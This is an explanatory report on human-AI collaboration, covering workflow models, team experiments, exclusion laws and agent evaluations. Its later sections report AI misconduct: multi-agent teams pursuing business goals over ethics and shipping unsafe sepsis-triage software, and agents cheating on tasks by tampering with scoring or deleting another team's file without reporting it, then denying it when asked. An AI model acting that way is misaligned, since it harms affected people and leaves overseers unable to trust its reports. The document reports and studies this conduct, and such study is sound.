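Demirer and colleagues measure this with a fragmentation index. The simple version they use for real jobs counts each unbroken run of AI-suited steps as one unit and each remaining step as another, then divides the number of units by the total number of steps. If a job has ten steps and four are suited to AI, the index is (6 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.7 when the four are consecutive, and 1 when no two are adjacent. Many forecasts of AI's effect on jobs instead count AI-suited steps, which gives 40% in both cases.

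A human-only rule in the middle of a workflow increases fragmentation, just as a step that AI can't do would. The rule disrupts the workflow least at the start or end, or next to a step that a person does anyway. In the monthly report, a human-only rule on the slides would leave the first four steps as one chain.

### Do real workplaces show this pattern?

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on O\*NET, a US government database that lists about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. Human raters had already judged which tasks AI could speed up substantially. To see which tasks people do with AI, the researchers used the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations with the chatbot Claude to O\*NET tasks. By that measure, people used AI for 13% of the tasks.

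O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers had the language model GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks in the most plausible sequence. They repeated two of their three tests on a catalogue of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, in which practitioners had written down the steps in order. The catalogue has 13,482 steps in 525 groups.

| Prediction | O\*NET occupations | Business processes |
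| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-done steps form runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random orders | Average run of 1.16 steps, against 1.09 in random orders |
| AI is more likely to do a step if it does the one before or after | Yes, by 4 to 6 percentage points after controls | Too few comparable steps to test |
| Jobs with scattered AI-suited steps use less AI | No clear effect | Yes |

The neighbour result is the most informative because it compares similar activities in different occupations. AI use two steps away made no clear difference after controls, which is consistent with chains that are still very short.

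The evidence on scattering has weakened. Demirer and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that scattered AI-suited steps reduced the use of AI at the level of whole jobs. In the October version, the estimates for occupations are small and could easily be zero. The effect does appear in the business processes, where the researchers argue it should be expected because the order comes from people who know the work. But the researchers had to borrow the AI labels for those processes from similar-looking O\*NET tasks, and only 15% of the steps had a close enough match. When they varied how close the match had to be, the size of the effect changed by a factor of more than five, though its direction stayed the same.

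To test how far task orders generated by a language model can be trusted, Demirer and colleagues shuffled 345 documented processes and asked GPT-5-mini to restore them. It put 70% of neighbouring steps in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and recovered the complete sequence in 24% of cases. On eight logs of real work, including police fines, hospital care for sepsis and university travel claims, it ordered 79% of all pairs correctly. Some of its errors came from ambiguous labels. In a log of travel expenses, for example, it placed "Request Payment" first, as if an employee were asking for money, when it was the finance system's second-to-last step.

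So the orders contain real information, but about three in ten neighbouring pairs are backwards, and these tests depend on which steps are neighbours. Different prompts gave similar results, but this is only mildly reassuring because the model's orders matched each other much more closely than they matched the practitioners' orders. Many occupations may not have a single order, since someone like a public relations specialist doesn't work through a list of duties from top to bottom.

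The labels show that people used AI for two neighbouring tasks, but not whether anyone checked the work in between. A run of two could therefore be a chain or two separate chats with a careful check after each. The results are correlations, so they are consistent with chaining but don't establish that it causes the pattern.

### Should the person or the AI go first?

In the model above, the order of the work is fixed and the firm chooses who does each part. Sometimes a firm can also choose whether the human or the AI starts. For example, an analyst could write a precise plan for the AI to carry out, or ask the AI for twenty possible explanations and pick one.

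*Modelling AI-Human Collaboration as a Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025; latest version titled *When Should AI Follow?*) compares these arrangements in a simulation. Each simulated worker makes a series of decisions, scored 1 if adequate and 0 if inadequate. The next decision is adequate if a weighted average of the worker's recent scores is at least 0.5. The simulated person gives more weight to the latest scores, while the simulated AI weights them all equally.

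For example, suppose the last five results were 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The AI averages them to 0.6 and gets the next one right. The person gives them weights of 1 to 5, which produces (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 0.4, and gets it wrong. A person in this model can quickly fall out of a good run or recover from a bad one, while the AI tends to stay in either kind of run.

When the two work on separate tasks, the joint score is highest if the AI's task is about five times as long as the person's and the person's decisions depend on only a few earlier ones. When the tasks are sequential, whoever goes second starts from some of the first worker's results. The simulation then favours a different order depending on the person:

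- If the person does well, the person should go first. The AI carries the good run forward, and this arrangement scores higher on average than the best AI-first result.
- If the AI goes first, the person makes use of only a small part of what it produced. Even in the better AI-first settings, the AI generates more than 3.5 times as many promising partial solutions as the person uses.
- If the person goes first and does badly, an AI that remembers those results repeats the failure. One that ignores them and decides at random does somewhat better.

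In the earlier version of the paper, AI-first work held up best when the person's task depended moderately on the AI's. In the latest version, AI-first work gets worse as that dependence increases, so the advice is to keep the two tasks loosely connected. Sen and Jakkaraju also no longer describe the random AI as a model of hallucination, because real hallucinations are confident, systematic errors.

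Starting with a person who performs well has an advantage partly because the joint score is the average of the two workers' scores, so selecting runs in which the person did well raises it directly. Sen and Jakkaraju acknowledge that the AI's part follows from the arithmetic of its updating rule, and say that the simulation adds the conditions under which the advantage lasts. Those conditions are unsettled, because they report in the main results that the advantage is strongest when the AI inherits a long stretch of the person's work, but their more detailed figures show the highest and steadiest scores when it inherits only two to four results.

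The latest version adds a test on real data, predicting how share prices react to company takeovers. The researchers fitted models to 16,930 deals from 2008 to 2013 and tested them on the same number from 2014 to 2020. For the human-first models, the researchers picked variables from theory and an algorithm refined the model. For the AI-first models, the algorithm searched all the variables and their combinations, and a statistical filter replaced the person who would choose among the results. Nine of the ten human-first models predicted better than their AI-first counterparts, but only three of the ten comparisons were statistically significant, and no model beat predicting the past average. Since no person chose among the results in the AI-first models, this is better evidence for selecting variables carefully than for putting people before AI.

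It still makes sense to start with a well-specified question, and this fits the chain model. An analyst who spends ten minutes defining what counts as a cancellation makes every later AI step more likely to succeed, without interrupting the chain.

### Using the freed time on the remaining steps

The chain model counts the minutes that AI saves but leaves out what people do with them. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study a worker who spends those minutes on the remaining steps. The name comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 compared production to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed because one rubber seal, an O-ring, failed. In such work, the qualities of the separate tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the rest. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most of the steps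 of a recipe.

Suppose a person does all five steps of the report at 80% quality. Multiplying the five gives 0.8⁵, or 33%, for the whole report. If AI takes over two steps at only 75%, and the person uses the freed time to raise the other three to 90%, the product is 0.75² × 0.9³, or 41%. The report improves even though the AI is worse than the person at both of its steps. A reviewer who checked each step separately would see that two had got worse and might conclude that the AI should not have done them.

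The freed hours also helped in the cancellation messages example, but there they improved other cases, while here they improve the same piece of work. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that comparing people and machines one task at a time is incomplete, because automating one task changes the value of automating the others. A firm may have to automate several tasks together or none. They also find that workers' income can rise when AI takes only part of the job, because improving the automated steps makes the remaining human steps more valuable. The gain in quality depends on staff keeping the freed time for those remaining steps. If the company instead gives the analyst twice as many reports, the other three steps stay at 80% and the product falls to 29%.

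### When is a mixed organisation cheapest?

A company may keep people on some steps because mistakes there are expensive, even if AI would save time. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, July 2026) models a company that assigns each task to a person or an AI according to cost plus risk, where risk includes unreliable output, legal trouble and damage to the company's reputation. The AI's cost includes its training, which the company can spread over every task that uses it.

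Their main assumption is that making AI more capable raises its cost no faster than greater skill raises a person's pay. One might expect AI then to replace everyone eventually. But people and AI can still coexist if the risks differ enough between tasks, even without a rule that requires a minimum share of human work. Suppose the company produces an internal chart and a filing for a regulator:

| | Person: cost + expected risk | AI: cost + expected risk |
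| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal chart | $40 + $1 = $41 | $5 + $2 = $7 |
| Regulatory filing | $40 + $10 = $50 | $5 + $80 = $85 |

Using people for both tasks costs $91, and using AI for both costs $92. Giving the chart to AI and the filing to a person costs $57. This organisation is mixed, but neither task is, since each has only one worker.

Banerjee and Singh describe what a cost-minimising firm should do if their assumptions hold, and don't claim to predict what firms will do. The risk figure is hard to estimate in practice, because a company that has never let AI write a regulatory filing has little basis for the $80.

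Risk can also justify a human-only step inside a chain, but the reduction in risk has to outweigh all the time lost by breaking the chain, not just the time spent on that step. In the monthly report, breaking the chain added 24.8 minutes, or about $25 if staff time costs $60 an hour. If a bad analysis costs the company $2,500, the human-only rule saves money only if it prevents more than one such mistake in every hundred reports.

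## What happens when AI joins a team of people?

On average, one person working with one AI performs worse than the better of the two working alone. A company that gives an analyst an AI also has to decide whether she still needs a human colleague. To find out, researchers have to vary the number of people and the presence of AI separately, and few have done so.

### One person or two, with AI or without

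*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment conducted between May and July 2024 with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Participants spent a day developing new products, packaging or marketing for real problems in their own business units. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in a pair of one commercial and one research specialist, and to work with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Experts who didn't know how anyone had worked then rated each solution from 1 to 10.

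| Who worked on it | Solutions | Quality compared with one person without AI (standard deviations) | Share rated in the top 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

A second person improved the average solution by 0.24 standard deviations without AI, but by only 0.02 with it. AI helped pairs less than it helped individuals, and its gain for pairs, about 0.15, could be due to chance. So for average quality, AI and a colleague were largely substitutes. One reason may be that both broaden a specialist's view. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-oriented ones, but this difference disappeared with AI.

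A company that wants one excellent idea might do as well with two people working separately with AI as with a pair, as long as someone can tell which solution is better. In the last column, pairs with AI were about twice as likely as individuals with AI to produce a top solution, but a pair also uses two people's time. If two people each worked alone with AI, the chance that at least one would reach the top 10% would be 1 − 0.923², or 14.8%, assuming their results are independent, which is almost the same as the pair's 15.0%.

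People without AI were better at identifying their best idea. Each individual or pair wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. AI raised the quality of all five and left the gap between best and worst about the same. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, while individuals and pairs with AI did so about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. AI users' chosen ideas were still better on average, because they were choosing from a better set.

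This fits the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis, where mixed work did better at creating things than at deciding. Participants may never have asked AI to choose, so the result doesn't show that AI judges ideas poorly. The researchers suggest that AI flattered people's first ideas, or that people understood ideas less well when AI had helped to write them. An organisation could use AI to generate ideas and then have people choose without it, but the experiment didn't test this.

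Some of the quality gain may also be due to longer proposals. Individuals without AI wrote 381 words on average, and those with AI wrote more than twice as many. The experts didn't know who had used AI, but they could see which proposals were more detailed.

### An AI partner in place of a human one

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) directly compared human and AI partners in an advertising experiment. Each of 2,234 people recruited online worked with either another person or an AI agent built on GPT-4o. Every pair had 40 minutes in a shared workspace to make ads for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an ad. Participants weren't told until afterwards what kind of partner they had, though 94.5% of those with an AI guessed correctly.

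People with an AI partner made 50% more ads per worker than people with a human partner. The totals imply about 5.8 ads each, compared with 3.8. Human pairs made more ads per team, about 7.7, but with twice the staff. On a scale from 1 to 7, raters scored the text of the human-AI ads 0.32 points higher and their images 0.14 points lower. The human-AI texts were also more alike, which is a drawback for a company that wants to try out different messages.

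Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. On average, ads from the two kinds of pair did equally well on click rates, cost per click and the time readers spent on the report. Ju and Aral think better text and weaker images cancelled each other out. The evidence on text is reasonable, since ads rated one point higher on text got about 3.5% more clicks. The evidence on images is weak, because the link between image quality and cost per click could be due to chance. A simpler explanation is that the differences were too small to matter much. At 3.5% per point, a 0.32-point lead in text is worth about 1% more clicks.

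The gain in output is also hard to interpret, because nobody worked alone. The AI may have sped people up, or human partners may have slowed each other down. In human pairs, both people had to confirm each ad before it counted, and they spent a larger share of their messages on social and emotional matters. Yet human pairs who chatted more in this way produced more ads, whereas people who chatted socially with an AI partner produced ads that raters liked less. These are correlations, so changing how people talk might not change the results.

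### One AI for the team or one for each member

An earlier study, *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong, 2024), tested whether giving every team member their own AI helps more than sharing one. It involved 435 professionals and students in 122 teams of three to five. Each team wrote articles on job hunting for students and a digital strategy for a traditional retail chain. Teams had no AI, one shared ChatGPT account running GPT-4, or one account per member. In a second experiment, 139 people did the same tasks alone with AI.

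| Who worked on it | Average quality, out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| Team without AI | 5.59 |
| Team with one AI | 5.99 |
| Team with one AI per member | 5.97 |
| One person with AI | 5.22 |

The first AI raised quality by 0.4 points, and additional AIs added nothing on average. Teams with several AIs also had more very good and very bad results. Among these teams, those where one or two members wrote most of the prompts tended to do better. A company could start with one AI per team and one member who uses it in depth, although the study didn't assign anyone to that role.

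Here, one person with AI did worse than a team without it, whereas at Procter & Gamble one person with AI did at least as well as a pair. Team size may explain part of the difference, and so may effort, because people working alone with AI finished much sooner than the teams. When Li and colleagues adjusted for time spent, the gap between these individuals and the teams without AI was no longer clear. But people who choose to spend longer may also care more about the task, so we can't tell from this adjustment what would happen if a company gave individuals more time. The individuals also took part in a separate experiment, so people weren't randomly assigned to work alone or in a team.

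None of these three experiments tested AI alone, so they can't measure synergy. They also used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are far behind the models of late 2026, so the sizes of the gains are out of date even if the patterns hold.

### When people think their teammate is an AI

AI can also change how the people around it work. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality, with each member controlling part of its movement. Ten teams were made up of ordinary participants. In the other twelve, the third member was "Alice", a human expert at the task whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI.

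The teams with Alice passed through fewer rings than the all-human teams. The published test statistic implies a very large gap, about two standard deviations, though samples this small often exaggerate differences. The gap was clear on intermediate and hard courses but not on easy ones. Alice's human teammates moved their controls more often than people in all-human teams, even though Alice made about as many moves as the human third members did. They also talked less, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the all-human teams did better even in rounds where nobody was allowed to speak.

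Qin and colleagues conclude that the presence of a supposed AI disrupted the team. That is plausible, but their design can't separate the effect of believing a teammate was an AI from the effect of who was playing. The all-human teams took part in an earlier phase of the study, and their third member was a novice learning alongside the others. Alice, the supposed AI, was an experimenter trained to behave consistently, who may have adapted less to teammates. A better test would use the same expert in every team and tell half the teams that she was human.

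If belief is the cause, an employer can't fix this problem just by buying a more capable AI, because Alice was already an expert. Practice together didn't fix it either. Over three sessions, participants came to trust Alice more and find her more helpful, but their teams still did worse.

### Group decisions

A group making a decision can use AI as one more opinion or as a facilitator that helps members use what they already know. *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) tested the first use with 46 students and 19 logic puzzles. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that 13 (68%) were right. Students who worked alone with the AI gave the right final answer 69% of the time, about the same as the AI. Groups of four were right 79% of the time when they saw the AI's answer before discussing the puzzle, and 75% when they discussed it first.

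So the groups beat the AI, unlike the individuals. But even the larger of the two leads could be due to chance, because the study had only six groups according to its description, or seven according to its statistics. The comparison of the two orders is even weaker, because groups that saw the AI's answer first had two minutes to discuss it, while the others had one.

Natali and colleagues counted errors in groups that talked before seeing the AI's answer. Combining the members' private answers gave 38 errors. A minute of discussion cut this to 32, and seeing the AI's answer, with another minute to talk, cut it to 19. The AI step therefore removed about twice as many errors as the first discussion, although some of that improvement may have come from the extra minute. This conflicts with the paper's description of discussion among peers as the most powerful boost to performance.

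The best evidence for the facilitator role comes from a larger experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), in which 138 groups of three chose whom to hire. Everyone saw some of the facts about the candidates, and each member also had facts that the others didn't. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the best candidate becomes clear only when members share what they know. The subscription company faces a similar problem when the analyst has the cancellation figures, a salesperson has heard the complaints and only the product manager knows about a billing fault.

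Without help, 32.6% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 56.5% when a language model sent messages to guide the discussion. The model didn't have the answer, so it can't have helped by passing it on. Some groups received its messages in the shared chat and others privately, member by member. Both versions worked, but participants preferred the shared one.

The comparison with AI alone is missing here too. If each person had typed their private facts into the model, it might have picked the right candidate more often than the groups did. The decision would then be AI-only work, even though people supplied all the information. An organisation that has other reasons for wanting people to decide can still use the result, because nearly 24 more groups in every hundred picked the right candidate.

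### Simulated colleagues

Experiments with real teams are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models to play the people. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports 1,482 sessions on 38 archaeology problems, such as finding the century in which copper use first peaked. One AI agent worked alone or with one or two simulated colleagues. One colleague was instructed to act as a data specialist, and the other as a researcher who pays attention to the wording of the question. The same model, DeepSeek V3.2, played every part.

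The agent alone scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. With either of two colleagues it scored 0.69 or 0.68, and with both it scored 0.63. Extra colleagues added discussion, but the final answer often left out their useful remarks. In the copper problem, the data specialist asked for broader evidence, but the agent kept using its own method, and the team answered 9th century BCE instead of 35th.

Kotalwar and colleagues then added two kinds of structure. The first was a shared memory, in which the team recorded each member's expertise and duties, and the evidence a good answer would need, before starting work. The second was a set of approval gates, which kept certain actions from taking effect until a particular member approved them.

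| Team | No added structure | Shared memory only | Gates only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent and data specialist | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both colleagues | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The three-member team gained most, and it gained more from approval gates and shared memory together than from either alone. One likely reason is that a gate helps only if the right member controls it. In the gates-only version, the researchers assigned gates by type of action. When the team also had a shared memory, it decided which actions needed approval and who should give it.

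These differences are uncertain because each average has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.07. The best team's lead of 0.05 over the agent alone could easily be due to chance. The structure also increased the three-member team's messages from about 6 per session to 18. Simulated colleagues can send those for very little money, but a real team would need time to write and read them.

The simulation is better suited to studying the drawbacks of coordination than the benefits of expertise. Real colleagues know things the AI doesn't, such as what a customer said on the phone. The simulated specialists had different instructions but the same underlying model, so the agent lost little by working alone. The finding that extra simulated colleagues hurt performance is therefore a reason to test approval gates with real teams, but it doesn't justify removing people from those teams.

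### Teams made only of AI agents

A company can also replace the whole team with AI agents that divide the work among themselves. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares such teams with single agents on twelve tasks where business goals conflict with ethical ones. On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. In ten consulting tasks, single agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.9 points higher for ethics than teams did, on a scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because single agents refused the job more often. When a member of a team refused, the other agents stopped emailing it and carried on with the job. The gap was still 2.3 points with all refusals left out.

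*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause of the gap and ways to close it. In one task, a manager agent divided a programming job among eight coder agents. They had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and sending a patient home costs $500, so the budget allows treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients. Since 28 of the 100 had sepsis, software that kept to the budget would miss at least half of the cases.

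With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the last two. But more capable models don't always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

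Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd often fail to help. Each coder looked after its own module. The teams were less likely than the single agent to run the finished software on real patient data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4.

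They then changed how the team worked. The figures below are averages across the five models.

| Change | Gain in sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team |
| --- | --- |
| Group chat | 12.5 points, possibly chance |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points |

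The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file, whoever had written it. Teams with a lead tested the whole system more often and fixed more of the problems they found. The written specification barely changed how often agents tested the system, but it seems to have made them more cautious within their own modules, which may be why combining it with a safety lead worked best.

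Peer review was much less reliable. The researchers tried using dedicated reviewers, other coders and the manager, and in some versions told them to consider the safety of the entire system, but none of these reliably closed the gap. A company that requires approval for every piece of an AI team's work could therefore still end up with an unsafe system, at least if the approvers are also AI agents.

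Because the two goals conflict, the lead caught more sepsis cases by treating more patients and spending more money. The study takes the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one, so a hospital that preferred a different balance would judge the teams differently. The evidence on the cause is also weaker than the drop from 24 points to 4 suggests. The AI model that labelled the agents' behaviour was given the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

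The combination of lead and specification did carry over fairly well. On the news task, it brought teams to within a few points of a single agent for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, whose team stayed 8 points behind. In the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's. All the models came from Anthropic and every lead was an AI, so these results don't show whether a person in that role would do better, or would have time to read what eight agents produce.

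## Which exclusion rules exist, and what do they protect?

Most laws that people call bans on AI only prohibit AI from deciding alone. Complete bans on AI cover small classes of work, and the clearest rule that excludes humans is much older than today's AI.

### Decisions with legal effects

Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing". The decision must have legal effects for the person or affect them about as seriously, as when software refuses someone a loan. There are three exceptions:

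- The automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, need either explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest, and both require safeguards.

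Human involvement doesn't always take a decision outside Article 22, even though the article refers to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score already counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. Article 22 therefore still applies when a bank clerk makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score.

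The EU is now revising the article. An April 2026 note in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) keeps the prohibition but clarifies that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make the contract exception much easier to use. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that member states agreed their negotiating position in October and still have to negotiate the final law.

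Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that new Articles 22A to 22D replace Article 22 in the UK. Under the UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, the restriction on AI deciding alone mainly covers decisions that use sensitive data. For most other significant decisions, AI can decide alone if the organisation informs the person and lets them respond, contest the result and get a human to intervene, so human review happens after the decision and only if someone asks for it.

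### A duty to make oversight possible

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. This general duty isn't an exclusion rule, though Article 14 often appears in lists of human-in-the-loop laws, because no person has to check each result before it takes effect. A company could comply while running a system in AI-only mode, as long as the oversight suited the risk.

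The same article contains one real exclusion rule. When AI identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which include some of the most consequential uses.

None of this applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment moved the start date for one group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. That group includes systems used in hiring, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The date for AI built into products that have their own safety laws is now 2 August 2028.

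### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054* (2025) comes closest to a full ban. It bars licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, detect emotions or mental states, or produce treatment plans or recommendations that the therapist hasn't reviewed and approved. Companies may not offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation.

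Therapists can still use AI to schedule appointments, process bills and keep records, and to analyse anonymised data subject to their review. If a session is recorded or transcribed, the client must first agree in writing to the use of AI. The law also exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy. Its definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so the four limits don't expressly cover psychiatrists.

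The Illinois law combines two kinds of exclusion rule. Only humans may talk with clients or read their emotions, but a treatment plan can be mixed work.

Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that Colorado and Maine have since adopted most of the Illinois restrictions. Vermont instead lets mental health professionals use AI tools if the tools meet privacy rules and the professionals review and approve the services.

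### Insurers that deny care

Many US health insurers require approval before they will pay for a treatment. By August 2025, six states had laws barring AI from rejecting such requests on its own, according to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025). These laws generally forbid AI to deny, delay or modify care unless a health professional in the relevant field reviews and approves the decision.

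The details differ. Arizona's final version doesn't single out AI. The American Medical Association describes it as requiring the insurer's medical director to review each denial personally, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists several more variations:

- In Iowa, AI may do the first review but can't be the sole basis for a denial.
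- In Washington, only a licensed physician or other health professional may deny a request on medical grounds.
- In Illinois, from 2028, a person must make or review every decision to pay a claim at a lower rate than the provider billed.

These rules restrict denials, and most of them let insurers use AI alone to approve requests. Human review is therefore less risky for patients than the earlier evidence on overruling AI might suggest, because a reviewer who sees only proposed denials can reverse a wrong denial but can't reverse a correct approval. If the reviewer overrules a correct denial, the insurer pays for care the patient didn't need.

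The laws also have a large gap because, as KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* points out, states can't regulate the self-insured health plans that many employers use.

### Keeping people out of the machine

The US federal machine-guarding standard, 29 CFR 1910.212, excludes people rather than machines. It requires a machine that could injure its operator to have a guard that keeps every part of the operator's body out of the danger zone during the operating cycle. A worker can load a press and start it, but can't reach in to straighten a part while the press is running.

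Repairs come under a separate standard, which generally requires workers to cut off and lock the machine's power first. Minor adjustments during normal production are exempt if they are routine, repetitive and integral to the work, and other measures protect the worker effectively.

The standard applies whether AI, a timer or a foot pedal controls the machine. It excludes people because they could lose a hand, even if they would do the step better than the machine. A company that stops staff from correcting records by hand during the nightly data pull does so because it expects their corrections to make the records worse. It would need evidence on accuracy to justify that rule, whereas evidence on injuries is enough to justify the machine guard.

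| Rule | Kind | What it still allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 22 | No AI deciding alone | Human-only and mixed work; AI-only under the three exceptions |
| AI Act Article 14, general duty | Not an exclusion rule | Every mode, if people can oversee and stop the system |
| AI Act Article 14, remote biometric identification | No AI deciding alone | Acting on a match that two people have verified |
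| Illinois, therapeutic communication and detecting emotions | No AI | Human-only work |
| Illinois, treatment plans | No AI deciding alone | Plans that the therapist reviews and approves |
| State insurer laws | No AI deciding alone, for denials | Usually, approvals by AI alone |
| US machine guarding | No people in the danger zone | People setting up, starting and stopping the machine |

None of these laws forbids mixed work while allowing both people and AI to work alone. Legislators seem to assume that adding a person does no harm, although on tasks where AI outperforms people, mixed work has on average been less accurate than AI alone.

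### Someone to hold responsible

An AI system can't lose its licence or pay damages. The Illinois law deals with this by making the therapist fully responsible for everything the AI produces, so an injured client at least knows whom to complain about.

Making a person responsible for a system doesn't guarantee that they control it, though. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake, but was looking away from the road. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Federal investigators had also faulted the company for not supervising its drivers adequately.

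The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely control. A rule that names a responsible person is fairer, and probably safer, if that person has the time and authority to change the outcome.

### Rare and severe errors

A referee of the 2024 meta-analysis objected that average accuracy can hide a disastrous error. Ordinary testing can easily miss one too. If an AI makes no disastrous errors in 300 test cases, its true rate of such errors could still be about 1 in 100, because the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without such an error. Until a company has that evidence, a fixed rule against AI deciding alone can be a sensible precaution.

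But the person it adds has to notice errors, which are rare when the AI is very reliable, and people are bad at noticing rare things. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

The machine guard still works when the operator's mind wanders. A company that fears one particular disaster may be better protected by making it impossible, for example by giving the AI no permission to delete customer records, than by asking someone to approve every action.

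### Results that nobody can check

When nobody can tell afterwards whether the work was good, an organisation can't measure how often AI gets it wrong. A therapy client who stops coming may have recovered or given up. AI agents that cheat create the same problem in office work, since their results can still look fine.

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios.

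| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. It describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A manager who checked only the free space would have thought the job had gone well.

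Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check either. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five models tested cheated at least once, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute hadn't prompted them to cheat, and it treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

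These figures support keeping some agents away from unsupervised work that nobody can check. They support a rule about AI in general less strongly, because the worst model in the table cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. A list of approved models, updated when new ones come out, would fit the evidence better. The rates come from test scenarios, so a company shouldn't expect the same rates in its own work.

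### Unfamiliar conditions

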